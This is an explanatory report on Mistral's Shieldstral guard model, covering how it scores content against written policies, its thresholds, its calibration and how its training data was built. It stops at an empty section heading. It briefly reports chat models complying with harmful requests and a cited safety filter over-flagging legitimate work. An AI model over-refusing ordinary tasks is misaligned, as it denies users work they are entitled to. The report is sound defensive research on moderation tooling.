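# Shieldstral: Mistral's open-weights classifier for checking text and images against written policies

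## What is Shieldstral, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Shieldstral, a safety classifier from the French company Mistral AI, is a model that checks whether content breaks a rule. The operator (whoever runs the model in a product) writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes physical violence, and supplies the text or image to check. The model returns a number between 0 and 1, which Mistral calls a safety score. The name is slightly misleading because a high score means "yes", which is the bad answer to a question about harm. If the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the operator's software flags the content.

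Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 with open weights, so anyone may download and run it. Many older classifiers learn a list of harm categories in training and apply it to every customer. Shieldstral has no such list, and Mistral bases its case for the model on the problems these lists cause.

### What a safety classifier does

Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests, but the models sometimes comply anyway. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a separate model that catches some of these failures. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as one of several layers of protection on top of the chat model's own training. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models at a fraction of the size*, they usually screen both the user's prompt before the chat model processes it and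 the response before the user sees it. The operator decides how to handle flagged messages, and might block them, send them to a human reviewer or pass the conversation to a more cautious model. Every request goes through the classifier, so delays and running costs add up quickly.

Prompts and responses need separate checks. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model, gives the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from the zoo. A harmful request can also get a harmless response. In one of Shieldstral's training examples, a user asks how to make a weapon at home and the assistant declines to help, so the correct label for "does this response promote violence?" is no.

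Some responses can't be understood without the prompt, such as "Yes, that should work", which could be about a cake or a bomb. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), the model's documentation page, therefore lists classifying prompt–response pairs as a task, alongside classifying prompts and responses separately. It also lists refusal detection, which checks only whether the assistant declined to answer. This task isn't directly about harm, but an operator can use it to find ordinary questions that the chat model refused, which a search for harmful content would miss.

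### The fixed taxonomy

In the traditional way to build a safety classifier, as OpenAI describes it, people collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a policy, the rule that content has to meet. The classifier trains on the labeled examples without receiving the policy, so it has to infer the boundary between safe and unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier, often after gathering new examples. Such a classifier has a fixed taxonomy, a list of harms that it learns in training and applies to every user.

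Classifiers trained this way are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI found that one trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that works directly from a written policy.

Llama Guard, which Meta published in December 2023, is the usual starting point for guard models built on large language models. Inan and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and wrote a taxonomy of six categories:

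- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

Meta's red team, who try to provoke failures in models, then labelled 13,997 prompts and responses to them. Three quarters of this data was used for training. Coverage was very uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm. The finished model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, adds the codes of the violated categories.

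Llama Guard's category list is sent as text with each request, so an operator can replace it. Meta trained the model for this by deleting the violated category from the list in some examples and changing the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories listed.

Inan and colleagues tested this on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions instead. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation tool. The small gain from swapping the categories is hard to interpret because the two taxonomies largely overlap and the score depended only on whether the model called a prompt unsafe. A model that ignored the new list would therefore have scored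 nearly as well.

The difference between fixed and adaptable classifiers therefore depends partly on what their developers intended. Mistral counts a model as adaptive if its developers meant the policy to be changed at the time of use, without retraining. This report uses "policy-adaptive" in the same sense.

### Mistral's two objections

The technical report *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) first argues that public safety datasets divide harm up in incompatible ways, so no single taxonomy fits them all. The moderation tools that Inan and colleagues at Meta compared in 2023 show similar differences. OpenAI's moderation service had eleven categories, with separate entries for self-harm, the intent to self-harm and instructions for it, while Microsoft's had four. Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, scored traits such as insults and profanity and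 had no category for self-harm or illegal weapons. Inan and colleagues called their own six categories a sample taxonomy because no standard existed. A developer who wants to train on all the public data must fit it to one list of categories, which loses some of the original distinctions.

The other objection is that whether content is harmful depends on the product it appears in. Content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health support platform, yet Calvi and colleagues observe that most existing guard models give it the same label in both places. A longer list of categories would help with the mismatched datasets but would do little about this, since a classifier using it would still give the same content the same label for every customer. Some operators also want rules that no general list of harms would contain. OpenAI mentions a gaming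 forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews.

Mistral puts the rule in the request instead of training it into the model. The operator writes the rule alongside some context and the content to check, and the model answers a single question instead of applying a taxonomy.

### The release

Mistral's technical report on Shieldstral is dated July 2026. Mistral released the model on 4 August, alongside *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The documentation labels version 1.0 a "public preview".

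Mistral built Shieldstral on the base version of Ministral-3-3B, its own small general-purpose language model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. A vision encoder called Pixtral converts images into a form the language model can process. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, names twelve languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Mistral trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 24,000 English words. In theory it accepts 256,000 tokens, but Mistral advises operators to stay within the training range.

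Shieldstral's name, announcement and technical report give its size as 3B, meaning 3 billion parameters, but Mistral's documentation lists 3.8 billion. The difference slightly affects Mistral's comparisons with other models. A rival with 20 billion parameters is 6.7 times the size of a model with 3 billion, but 5.3 times the size of one with 3.8 billion. A rival with 4 billion is hardly larger than a model with 3.8 billion.

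### Precision, recall, F1 and false positives

Most of the evidence about Shieldstral consists of F1 scores, which combine two simpler measures. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 messages, 100 of which break the policy. It flags 120 messages, of which 80 break the policy and 40 do not.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really break the policy: 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

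F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 73 per cent here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and 10 per cent precision. The ordinary average of those is 55 per cent, a respectable-looking number for a useless classifier, but its F1 is 18.

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the classifier wrongly flags. In the example, it is 40 out of 900, or 4.4 per cent. Those 40 mistakes also make up a third of all flags, which is why precision is only 67 per cent. A low false-positive rate can produce such a large share of the flags because acceptable messages are so numerous.

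F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is tested on 500 violations and 500 acceptable messages, its precision rises to 95 per cent and its F1 to about 87. A model can therefore get a much better F1 on a benchmark with plenty of harmful content than on a product's ordinary traffic, where most messages are acceptable.

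A developer can measure false positives alone by testing on material that contains no violations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports such a test of the company's own guard model, using three general-purpose image benchmarks that NVIDIA assumed to be entirely safe. The model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the samples in one benchmark, 0.1 per cent in another and 6 per cent in the third, or about 310 of its 5,188 samples.

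Such mistakes can make a product hard to use. The Decoder reports complaints about the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which by one outside count sent 8 to 9 per cent of tasks to a weaker model. Some of those tasks presumably did need to be redirected, but one medical physicist called the product unusable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in his work.

Mistral's tests use a threshold of 0.5, but operators can change it. Mistral's developer guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, explains that a threshold of 0.3 catches more violations but raises more false alarms, while 0.7 does the reverse.

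### The rival models and Mistral's claims

Mistral compares Shieldstral with ten other guard models. Five of them come up repeatedly:

- gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes a written policy and some text, and produces a chain of reasoning before its verdict. It has 20 billion parameters.
- Qwen3Guard-8B comes from the team behind the Chinese Qwen models. Qwen (2025) introduced it as a classifier for prompts and responses that gives risk levels as well as categories. One of the levels is "controversial", which counts as unsafe in the model's strict mode and as safe in its loose mode, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).
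- Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B, from NVIDIA, dates from June 2026 and handles both text and images. It has a default taxonomy, accepts custom policies as well, and can reason before answering or skip that step.
- Llama Guard 4 is Meta's 12-billion-parameter successor to the 2023 model, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as natively multimodal, which here means text and images. Its categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, as NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* notes.
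- ShieldGemma, from Google, covers four kinds of harm in text: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Google built it on its Gemma 2 models and released it in three sizes, the *ShieldGemma* (2024) paper reports; Mistral tested the one with 9 billion parameters.

Calvi and colleagues class gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 and ShieldGemma as adaptive, but not Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4. Operators could already give a guard model their own policy, and Nemotron 3.5 could already apply one to images, so Shieldstral is less novel than a comparison with fixed-taxonomy models might suggest. Mistral offers a small model that checks text and images against an operator's policy and answers with a single token, without first generating a chain of reasoning.

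Mistral reports that Shieldstral averages an F1 of 84.9 per cent on text benchmarks and matches or outperforms models nearly seven times its size. On benchmarks with images, Mistral reports an average of 83.8 per cent, the highest of the models it tested. It also reports a score of 91.3 per cent on a test it designed to measure how well a classifier follows policies outside its training categories.

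## How does a written policy become a score?

Each of Mistral's F1 scores summarises the results of many requests. For each request, the operator's software sends Shieldstral a rule and some content, reads two probabilities from the output and combines them into the safety score.

### What the operator sends

A request begins with a system message, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's text. Shieldstral's system message is the same for every request. According to Mistral's model card, it tells the model to judge whether the document "meets the requirements" in the query and the instruction, and to answer only "yes" or "no". It doesn't mention safety or harm, so the operator has to put the whole policy in the user message.

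The user message has three labelled fields. Instruct describes the setting and how strict to be, and can define what counts as unsafe. Mistral trained the model on strict, moderate and lenient wordings of this field, and recommends using the same Instruct text throughout a product. Query holds one yes-or-no question, which must be a full sentence and not a keyword such as "violence". Document holds the content to check, which can be a prompt, a response, both together, or an image with or without text.

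Suppose someone posts this message: "There's a gap in the reactor wall. Shoot through it and you can wipe out the whole lobby before anyone sees you." The operator can apply different rules to it without changing the Document field.

| Instruct | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| You moderate a forum for players of an online shooter. Talk about fighting inside the game is acceptable. Apply a moderate standard. | Does this message promote physical violence? | No |
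| You moderate a forum for players of an online shooter. Talk about fighting inside the game is acceptable. Apply a moderate standard. | Does this message explain how to exploit a bug in the game? | Yes |
| You moderate a message board for primary-school children. Apply a strict standard and flag borderline cases. | Does this message promote physical violence? | Probably yes |

Compared with the first row, the second changes only the question, and the third changes only the setting. The answers are what a careful human moderator might say, not outputs from Shieldstral.

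When the Document field contains both a prompt and a response, the question should specify which one to judge. Otherwise a harmful prompt may raise the score of a harmless response. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) tested other guard models for this problem. It paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the models to classify the response. With the unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard's share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points and Llama Guard 4's by 13. ShieldGemma's didn't change, because it has a separate template for judging responses. One of Mistral's examples for Shieldstral asks whether "this content" promotes violence, though the document contains both a request and a reply. "This response" would be clearer if the operator only wants to check the reply.

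### From two probabilities to one number

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then choosing one. Shieldstral does this once, for the first token of its answer, and the operator's software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In *Shieldstral*, Calvi and colleagues call the logarithms of these probabilities z_yes and z_no, and define the safety score as

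s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_yes) gives

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))),

which is the logistic function of the gap between z_yes and z_no. A gap of zero gives a score of 0.5. Large positive gaps give scores close to 1, and large negative gaps give scores close to 0.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.15. Taking the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. The second formula gives the same score, because the gap is ln 0.60 − ln 0.15 ≈ 1.39 and the logistic function of 1.39 is 0.80.

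The other 0.25 of the probability belongs to all the remaining tokens and doesn't affect the score. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.015 would therefore also give 0.80, even though the model would have put more than 90 per cent of its probability on tokens that don't answer the question. This should be rare, since Mistral's training penalised the model for giving probability to anything except the correct answer. An operator who expects unusual inputs could record the sum of the two probabilities alongside the score to spot these cases.

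Mistral's sample code for vLLM, a program for serving models, looks for "yes" and "no" among the 20 most likely tokens and returns a score of exactly 0.5 if it finds neither. The code flags content only when the score is above the threshold, so it doesn't flag this content at the standard threshold of 0.5.

### Earlier uses of the format

Google's ShieldGemma used much the same method in 2024. Its prompt contains a guideline and a question about whether the content violates it, and the score comes from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculated scores this way for nine other guard models, using the labels each model had learned, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

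The closest precedent for the wording of Shieldstral's prompt is the Qwen3 reranker, which the Qwen team released in 2025. It scores documents on whether they answer a search query, so that a search engine can put the best results first. Its prompt has the same three field names as Shieldstral's, and its system message is nearly identical. It also calculates its score by comparing "yes" with "no".

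Calvi and colleagues don't cite the Qwen3 reranker, so it's unclear whether Mistral took the format from it. A format borrowed from search would explain why Shieldstral calls a policy a "query" and why its system message never mentions safety. In effect, Mistral treats moderation as a search in which the policy is the query and a high score means the content matches it.

### Choosing a threshold

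At the standard threshold of 0.5, the software flags content whenever "yes" is more likely than "no". At 0.7, "yes" has to be at least 2.3 times as likely as "no", and at 0.9 it has to be nine times as likely. At 0.3, the software flags content even when "yes" is a little less than half as likely as "no".

Changing the threshold only affects content whose score lies between the old value and the new one, and there may be little of it. The LiteRT community, which converted Shieldstral to run on phones and laptops, measured the gap between z_yes and z_no on test samples. For text, the average size of the gap was 7.0, which corresponds to a score above 0.999 or below 0.001. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 affects only items with a gap of less than about 0.85 in either direction, so an operator who wants far fewer false alarms on text may have to try thresholds such as 0.99. Image scores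 were less extreme, with an average gap of 2.8.

The hardware also affects the score. When the LiteRT community ran the same compressed version of the model on a CPU and a GPU, the gap differed by 1.2 on average, enough to move an item's score from 0.5 to 0.77. Few verdicts changed at the standard threshold, but the community advises operators to tune any other threshold on the hardware they will use.

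### Questions that reverse the score

A high score indicates a problem only when "yes" means the content violates the policy. If the operator asks "Is this image safe?", a score of 0.95 is a reason to allow the image, but software that blocks high-scoring content would reject it.

This mistake is easy to make with Mistral's materials. One of the three sample questions at the start of Mistral's announcement is "Is this image safe to show to a minor?" The sample code on the model card labels the result an "unsafe score" and prints "UNSAFE" when the score passes the threshold, whatever the question was. An operator who used that question with the sample code would block suitable images and show children unsuitable ones.

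The operator can fix this by rewriting the question, or by flagging scores below the threshold instead of above it. Rewriting is safer for text. The scores for "Is this safe?" and "Is this unsafe?" come from separate requests, so the formula doesn't force them to add up to 1. About 30 per cent of the question wordings Mistral generated for image training were reversed, but Calvi and colleagues describe no similar step for text.

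Research on other models suggests that the form of a question can strongly affect the answer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked four general-purpose language models to choose between option A, which flagged the content, and option B, which didn't, and then swapped the letters. In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap reversed whether the model mostly missed content it should have flagged or mostly flagged acceptable content. On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo 2 7B at first missed 80 per cent of the items it should have flagged. After the swap, it missed only 2 per cent but wrongly flagged 73 per cent of the acceptable items. Rewording the policy without swapping the letters reversed the main type of error in only one combination. Hu didn't test Shieldstral, and swapping letters isn't the same as reversing a question, but operators should test both a question and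 its reverse before relying on either.

### Several rules at once

Most platforms have many rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. An operator could paste Bluesky's whole policy into the Instruct field, but Meta's would probably exceed Mistral's recommended maximum of 32,000 tokens even before the operator added the content to check.

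Mistral's main advice is to ask about one policy per request. The operator then knows which rule the content seems to break, and can set a low threshold for threats and a higher one for rudeness. But each extra policy requires another request, which takes more computation.

False alarms also add up when an operator asks several questions about each message. Suppose there are ten questions, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable messages. If the mistakes are independent, an acceptable message has a 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, chance of passing all ten, so the system wrongly flags about 9.6 per cent of acceptable messages. With 52 questions, the number of narrow categories in Mistral's own test of policy-following, it would wrongly flag about 41 per cent.

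In practice the mistakes will overlap, because a message wrongly flagged as violent may also be wrongly flagged as threatening. If each of ten questions has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the same messages are wrongly flagged every time, to 10 per cent, if no message is wrongly flagged twice. To guarantee an overall rate of 1 per cent, the operator would need to reduce the rate for each question to about 0.1 per cent. That requires higher thresholds, which would also let more violations through.

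For an overall verdict, Mistral suggests listing the categories in the Instruct field and asking a broad question such as "Is this content unsafe?" This takes one request and has one false-positive rate, but the score doesn't show which category the content falls under, and every category shares the same threshold.

The broad question can also produce many false alarms. The LiteRT community tried it on 200 samples from OpenAI's public moderation dataset, half of them unsafe, and reports a precision of about 78 per cent and a recall of about 96 per cent. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 27 of the 100 acceptable samples. The community didn't try separate questions on the same samples, so its test can't show which approach is more accurate.

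Some other models accept several policies in one request. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test that gave the model multiple policies at once and checked whether it classified each text correctly under all of them. This standard is demanding because a model that classified 99 per cent of texts correctly under each of ten policies would classify only about 90 per cent correctly under all ten, if its mistakes were independent.

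### A verdict without a reason

Shieldstral is fast partly because it answers with a single token, which leaves no room for an explanation. If it gives a long message a score of 0.8 for promoting violence, the operator can't tell which sentence led to the score. This makes it harder to handle a user's appeal or to work out whether a mistake came from the model or a badly worded rule.

Explanations can be especially useful when rules are badly worded. Majumdar and colleagues asked two general-purpose models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. On some posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen considered safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness while Qwen cited the exceptions. Someone revising the policy could see from these citations, but not from two different safety scores, that the definition and the exceptions need clearer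 limits.

A model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its verdict, and people may not find it convincing. When two of the researchers judged which model had cited better support for its decision, they agreed only weakly.

Another approach is to find the words that raised the score. Lek and colleagues did this with their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, by hiding one word at a time and recalculating the score. They suggest doing this when a user disputes a refusal. An operator could try something similar with Shieldstral, deleting one sentence at a time to see how far the score falls. A ten-sentence message would take ten more requests, so this is more practical for appeals than for everyday traffic.

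### Is the score calibrated?

Mistral says in its announcement that Shieldstral returns "a calibrated yes/no probability". A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is yes, so about 80 per cent of the items that score about 0.8 should break the rule. An accurate model can still be badly calibrated, for example if it scores every violation just above 0.5 and every acceptable item just below 0.5.

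Mistral has published no measurement showing that the score is calibrated. Calvi and colleagues use "calibrated" in the technical report to describe the model's decision boundaries and its fit to benchmarks, not the score. The model card refers only to a "continuous confidence score".

The usual measurement is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is s for a "yes" and 1 − s for a "no". They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

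ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 98 per cent and 93 per cent of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 75 per cent and 65 per cent are right. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

Guard models have generally done worse than this. Among the nine that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, the lowest average calibration error was 14.4 per cent for prompts and 11.4 per cent for responses, and the models tended to be overconfident. Even a guard model that classifies accurately can be poorly calibrated. WildGuard, for example, had an F1 of 92.8 per cent but a calibration error of 34.9 per cent on prompts designed to get around a chat model's safety training.

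Newer results are mixed. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models in 2026 and found average calibration errors ranging from 8.8 per cent (LLaDA-Guard) to 25.8 per cent. ShieldGemma 9B, whose scoring method is the closest to Shieldstral's, averaged 11.9 per cent, but ranged from 2.5 per cent on one benchmark to 21 per cent on another. Hu measured 17.8 per cent for the same model on a different set of tests. A single calibration figure for Shieldstral would therefore be a poor guide to its calibration on a particular product.

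However, single-token scores can be well calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3 per cent for a guard model that outputs only a label, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5 per cent. A guard model that reasoned first gave scores at 0 or 1 in 99.8 per cent of cases, so moving the threshold would change few of its decisions. The paper gives some support to Mistral's choice of a single token, but not to its claim about Shieldstral's calibration.

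The correction is called temperature scaling. The operator divides the gap between z_yes and z_no by a constant, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. With a constant of 3, a gap of 7 gives a score of 0.91 instead of 0.999. Hu found that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It doesn't make the classifier more accurate, because it doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

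Temperature scaling can't fully correct for a change in how common violations are. Suppose Shieldstral's scores were perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the items broke the rule, so that a score of 0.8 meant an 80 per cent chance of a violation. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky posts, only 2.7 per cent were unsafe. If the violations and the acceptable posts resembled those in the test set, the same score would mean about a 10 per cent chance. Mistral also duplicated training examples with the answer "yes" to offset the larger number of "no" examples, so the model's scores may reflect a higher rate of violations than ordinary traffic contains.

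The results on Bluesky fit this pattern. Shieldstral flagged 34 per cent of the random posts, and only 7 per cent of those flags were correct. If Majumdar and colleagues used the standard threshold of 0.5, every flagged post scored above 0.5. With calibrated scores, more than half of the flags should then have been correct. To read the scores as probabilities, an operator would need to label a sample of the product's own traffic and adjust the scores to fit the labels.

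## How was it trained to tell similar policies apart?

A guard model can accept a written policy and still judge content mainly by how harmful it looks. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG*. They took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should have changed from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent.

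Shieldstral could have ended up the same way if every harmful text in its training data had come with the answer "yes". It could then have answered correctly by recognising harm and ignoring the question. Mistral therefore trained it on contrastive pairs. The two examples in each pair differ only in the content or only in the question, and have opposite answers. Mistral's announcement describes the policies in its generated pairs as "deliberately similar, easily confused".

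### The 54.1 million samples

| Part of the training data | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text from public datasets | 45.2 million | 84% |
| Text generated by a language model | 4.4 million | 8% |
| Images, with or without text | 4.5 million | 8% |

A sample is one question about one piece of content, with its answer. The same text can appear in many samples, so the number of distinct texts and images must be lower than 54.1 million. *Shieldstral* doesn't give that number or list the public datasets, but it does give their subjects: safety, toxicity, hate speech, content moderation, the quality of chatbot responses, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chat model's safety training). Mistral prepared the image samples separately, because a language model can generate unsafe text but not unsafe images.

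### One format for every dataset

Safety datasets are hard to combine because their labels differ. One might mark each conversation as safe or unsafe, another might sort online comments into ten categories, and a third might record whether an assistant refused a request. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged the categories from nine datasets into 15 by matching similar ones, such as "violence and physical harm" in one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. Translating the old labels directly caused so many mismatches that they relabelled all 32,460 samples.

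Mistral instead keeps each dataset's categories and turns them into questions. Its researchers designed a set of conversion rules, called a processor, for each dataset based on the dataset's description. A hate speech label becomes the answer to "Does this message contain hate speech?", and a safe-or-unsafe label becomes the answer to "Is this content harmful?" The researchers don't have to decide whether "harassment" means the same thing in two datasets, because each dataset can have its own question.

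The processor also fills in the Instruct field. A language model wrote many paraphrases of each instruction. Mistral used strict instructions for jailbreaks, where the harm is often subtle, and moderate ones for general safety, hate speech and toxicity. Datasets about response quality and ordinary dialogue got lenient instructions, under which only clear harm counts.

These instructions help when datasets conflict. Without them, if a crude joke is labeled toxic in one dataset but not in another, the same question would have two different answers, with nothing to indicate which is right. Using different instructions for the two datasets lets the model learn both boundaries.

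However, this means the strictness level depended on the dataset. Calvi and colleagues describe no samples in which the same text gets a "yes" under a strict instruction and a "no" under a lenient one. The model may therefore have learned to associate strict wording with jailbreaks, rather than to lower its threshold for a "yes" across all kinds of content. An operator who wants to use strictness as a control should first test the same borderline messages under both wordings.

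Mistral also varied the question wording and layout of each sample. Every question has several phrasings, and the processor picks one at random. Prompts and responses appear in seven families of layout, including bracketed names, XML-style tags, Markdown headings and plain text without labels. This should make the model less sensitive to how an operator formats a request.

### Several questions about one text

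The public datasets can also provide contrastive pairs, since Mistral can ask more than one question about each text. For example, a dataset might label a post that threatens immigrants with violence by both the type of harm and the group targeted.

| Question about the post | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this message unsafe? | Yes |
| Does it promote violence? | Yes |
| Does it promote violence towards immigrants? | Yes |
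| Does it contain sexual content? | No |
| Does it promote violence towards children? | No |

The three positives range from broad to specific. One negative asks about a category the post doesn't fall under, and the other about a group it doesn't target. A model that answered "yes" to every question about a violent post would get both negatives wrong. Mistral also pairs safe texts with broad questions about harm, so that the model can still recognise content that breaks no rule.

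This method produces many more negatives than positives. For example, a post that falls under one of a dataset's ten categories can yield one positive and nine negatives. Mistral offsets this by duplicating each positive several times, with a new paraphrase of the instruction and question for each copy. Calvi and colleagues don't give the number of copies or the final ratio of "yes" to "no" answers.

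The negatives are also correct only if a missing label means "no", which may not be true if the annotators never checked the post for that category. Mo and colleagues found that 35 per cent of the unsafe samples in their relabelled collection fell under more than one category. A dataset that recorded only the main category would turn some of these into false negatives. If the threatening post also contained harassment, for example, the model would learn to answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

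### Removing disputed labels

Public safety datasets contain many labelling mistakes even before Mistral adds questions. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) audited Aegis 2.0, a human-labelled dataset that Mistral uses for some of its tests. They found 219 test items whose prompts also appeared in the training portion, 34 of them with the opposite label.

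To reduce such errors, Mistral used an open-source language model to check the labels for overall safety and for each category, and removed samples where the model's output didn't match the dataset's labels. Calvi and colleagues don't name the model or say how many samples Mistral removed.

This filter removes mistakes, but it can also remove correct labels on difficult cases. When Mo and colleagues used three language models to label their collection, the models' labels differed on 12,327 of the 32,460 samples, or 38 per cent. Human annotators chose the final labels for these. Mistral's filter would probably delete a smaller share, because it compares one model's label with one existing label, whereas Mo and colleagues required three models to give exactly the same list of categories. But the samples it deletes are likely to include borderline content, which would have been useful for teaching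 Shieldstral where a policy's limits lie. Any borderline samples that remain have labels that match how the language model classifies harm.

Mistral's model card acknowledges that some bias and noise remain in both the public and the generated data.

### Rewriting safe text into pairs

The public datasets mostly distinguish broad categories, such as violence and sexual content. An operator's rules may differ in much smaller ways, so Mistral generated 4.4 million samples about categories that are easy to confuse. The process starts from a tree of harm categories and has four steps:

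1. Mistral gives a language model a safe text, a target category and a sibling category. Siblings are neighbours in the tree, and each comes with a short description.
2. The language model rewrites the text so that it violates the target category but not the sibling.
3. In the same response, it writes one yes-or-no question about the target and another about the sibling.
4. Mistral pairs the rewritten text with each question. The answer to the target question is "yes", and the answer to the sibling question is "no".

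In one published example, two samples share a rewritten text that encourages someone to commit arson against sleeping people. The first asks whether the text encourages or glorifies physical violence, and the answer is "yes", while the second asks about a neighbouring category, and the answer is "no". Because the text is harmful in both samples, recognising harm doesn't help the model choose between the answers.

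The effect on training can be worked out from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each sample, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the model ignores the question and gives "yes" the same probability p for both samples in a pair. Its total loss is

−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals about 1.39. The model can only get below this by giving different answers to the two questions, and a model that always does so correctly can bring the loss close to zero.

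Mistral's loss treats the two samples separately and doesn't compare their scores. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trains a guard model for images by pairing each image with one policy that should block it and one that should allow it. An additional loss term compares the two scores and pushes the model to give the image a higher unsafe score under the blocking policy. The final stage of that training used 1,908 such groups, compared with Mistral's 4.4 million samples.

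Mistral's language model also rewrote chatbot responses, using the original prompt as context. It kept each rewritten text in the language of the original but wrote all the questions in English, so the generated data did not train Shieldstral on finely worded policies in other languages. An operator who moderates French or Japanese content may get better results by writing the question in English, though Mistral reports no comparison.

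### The tree of categories

The tree has 11 top-level categories:

- violence and physical harm
- sexual content and exploitation
- hate, discrimination and harassment
- criminal activity
- privacy and data protection
- health and safety
- political and social order
- intellectual property
- psychological and emotional harm
- system security and manipulation, which includes jailbreaks
- environmental harm and animal welfare

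Each of these has one to five subcategories, which divide into 73 leaf categories in total. Mistral derived the tree from 11 taxonomies in existing datasets, so the level of detail is uneven. The hate, discrimination and harassment category has 15 leaves, criminal activity has 13, and privacy has two.

A text that violates a leaf category in the tree also violates the subcategory and top-level category above it, so Mistral reuses the text as a "yes" sample for each. For example, a text about illegal guns would also be a "yes" for a question about violence in general. This teaches the model to apply both narrow and broad rules.

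But these extra samples shift the balance towards "yes". One rewrite for a leaf category gives three positives (the leaf, the subcategory and the top-level category) and one negative. A model that ignored the questions would now minimize its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.75, and at the standard threshold it would flag everything. Rewrites that target higher levels of the tree are more balanced. Calvi and colleagues don't give the overall proportion of "yes" samples. They also describe a simpler rewrite that has no target category and produces only a "yes" sample.

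Some of the inherited categories also overlap. The two privacy categories are "Privacy Violation" and "Personal Information Related". Probably few texts violate one without touching the other, but the method always needs a "no" for one of them. The sexual categories include both "Sexual Content" and "Sexual Explicit". If the language model couldn't keep such categories apart when it rewrote the text, Shieldstral learned wrong answers on the distinctions that the pairs were supposed to teach.

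Mistral designed a separate tree for testing that avoids this overlap, and used a second language model to check every test sample. Calvi and colleagues describe no such check for the generated training samples, although the model card mentions "multi-model verification" of the data without explaining it.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

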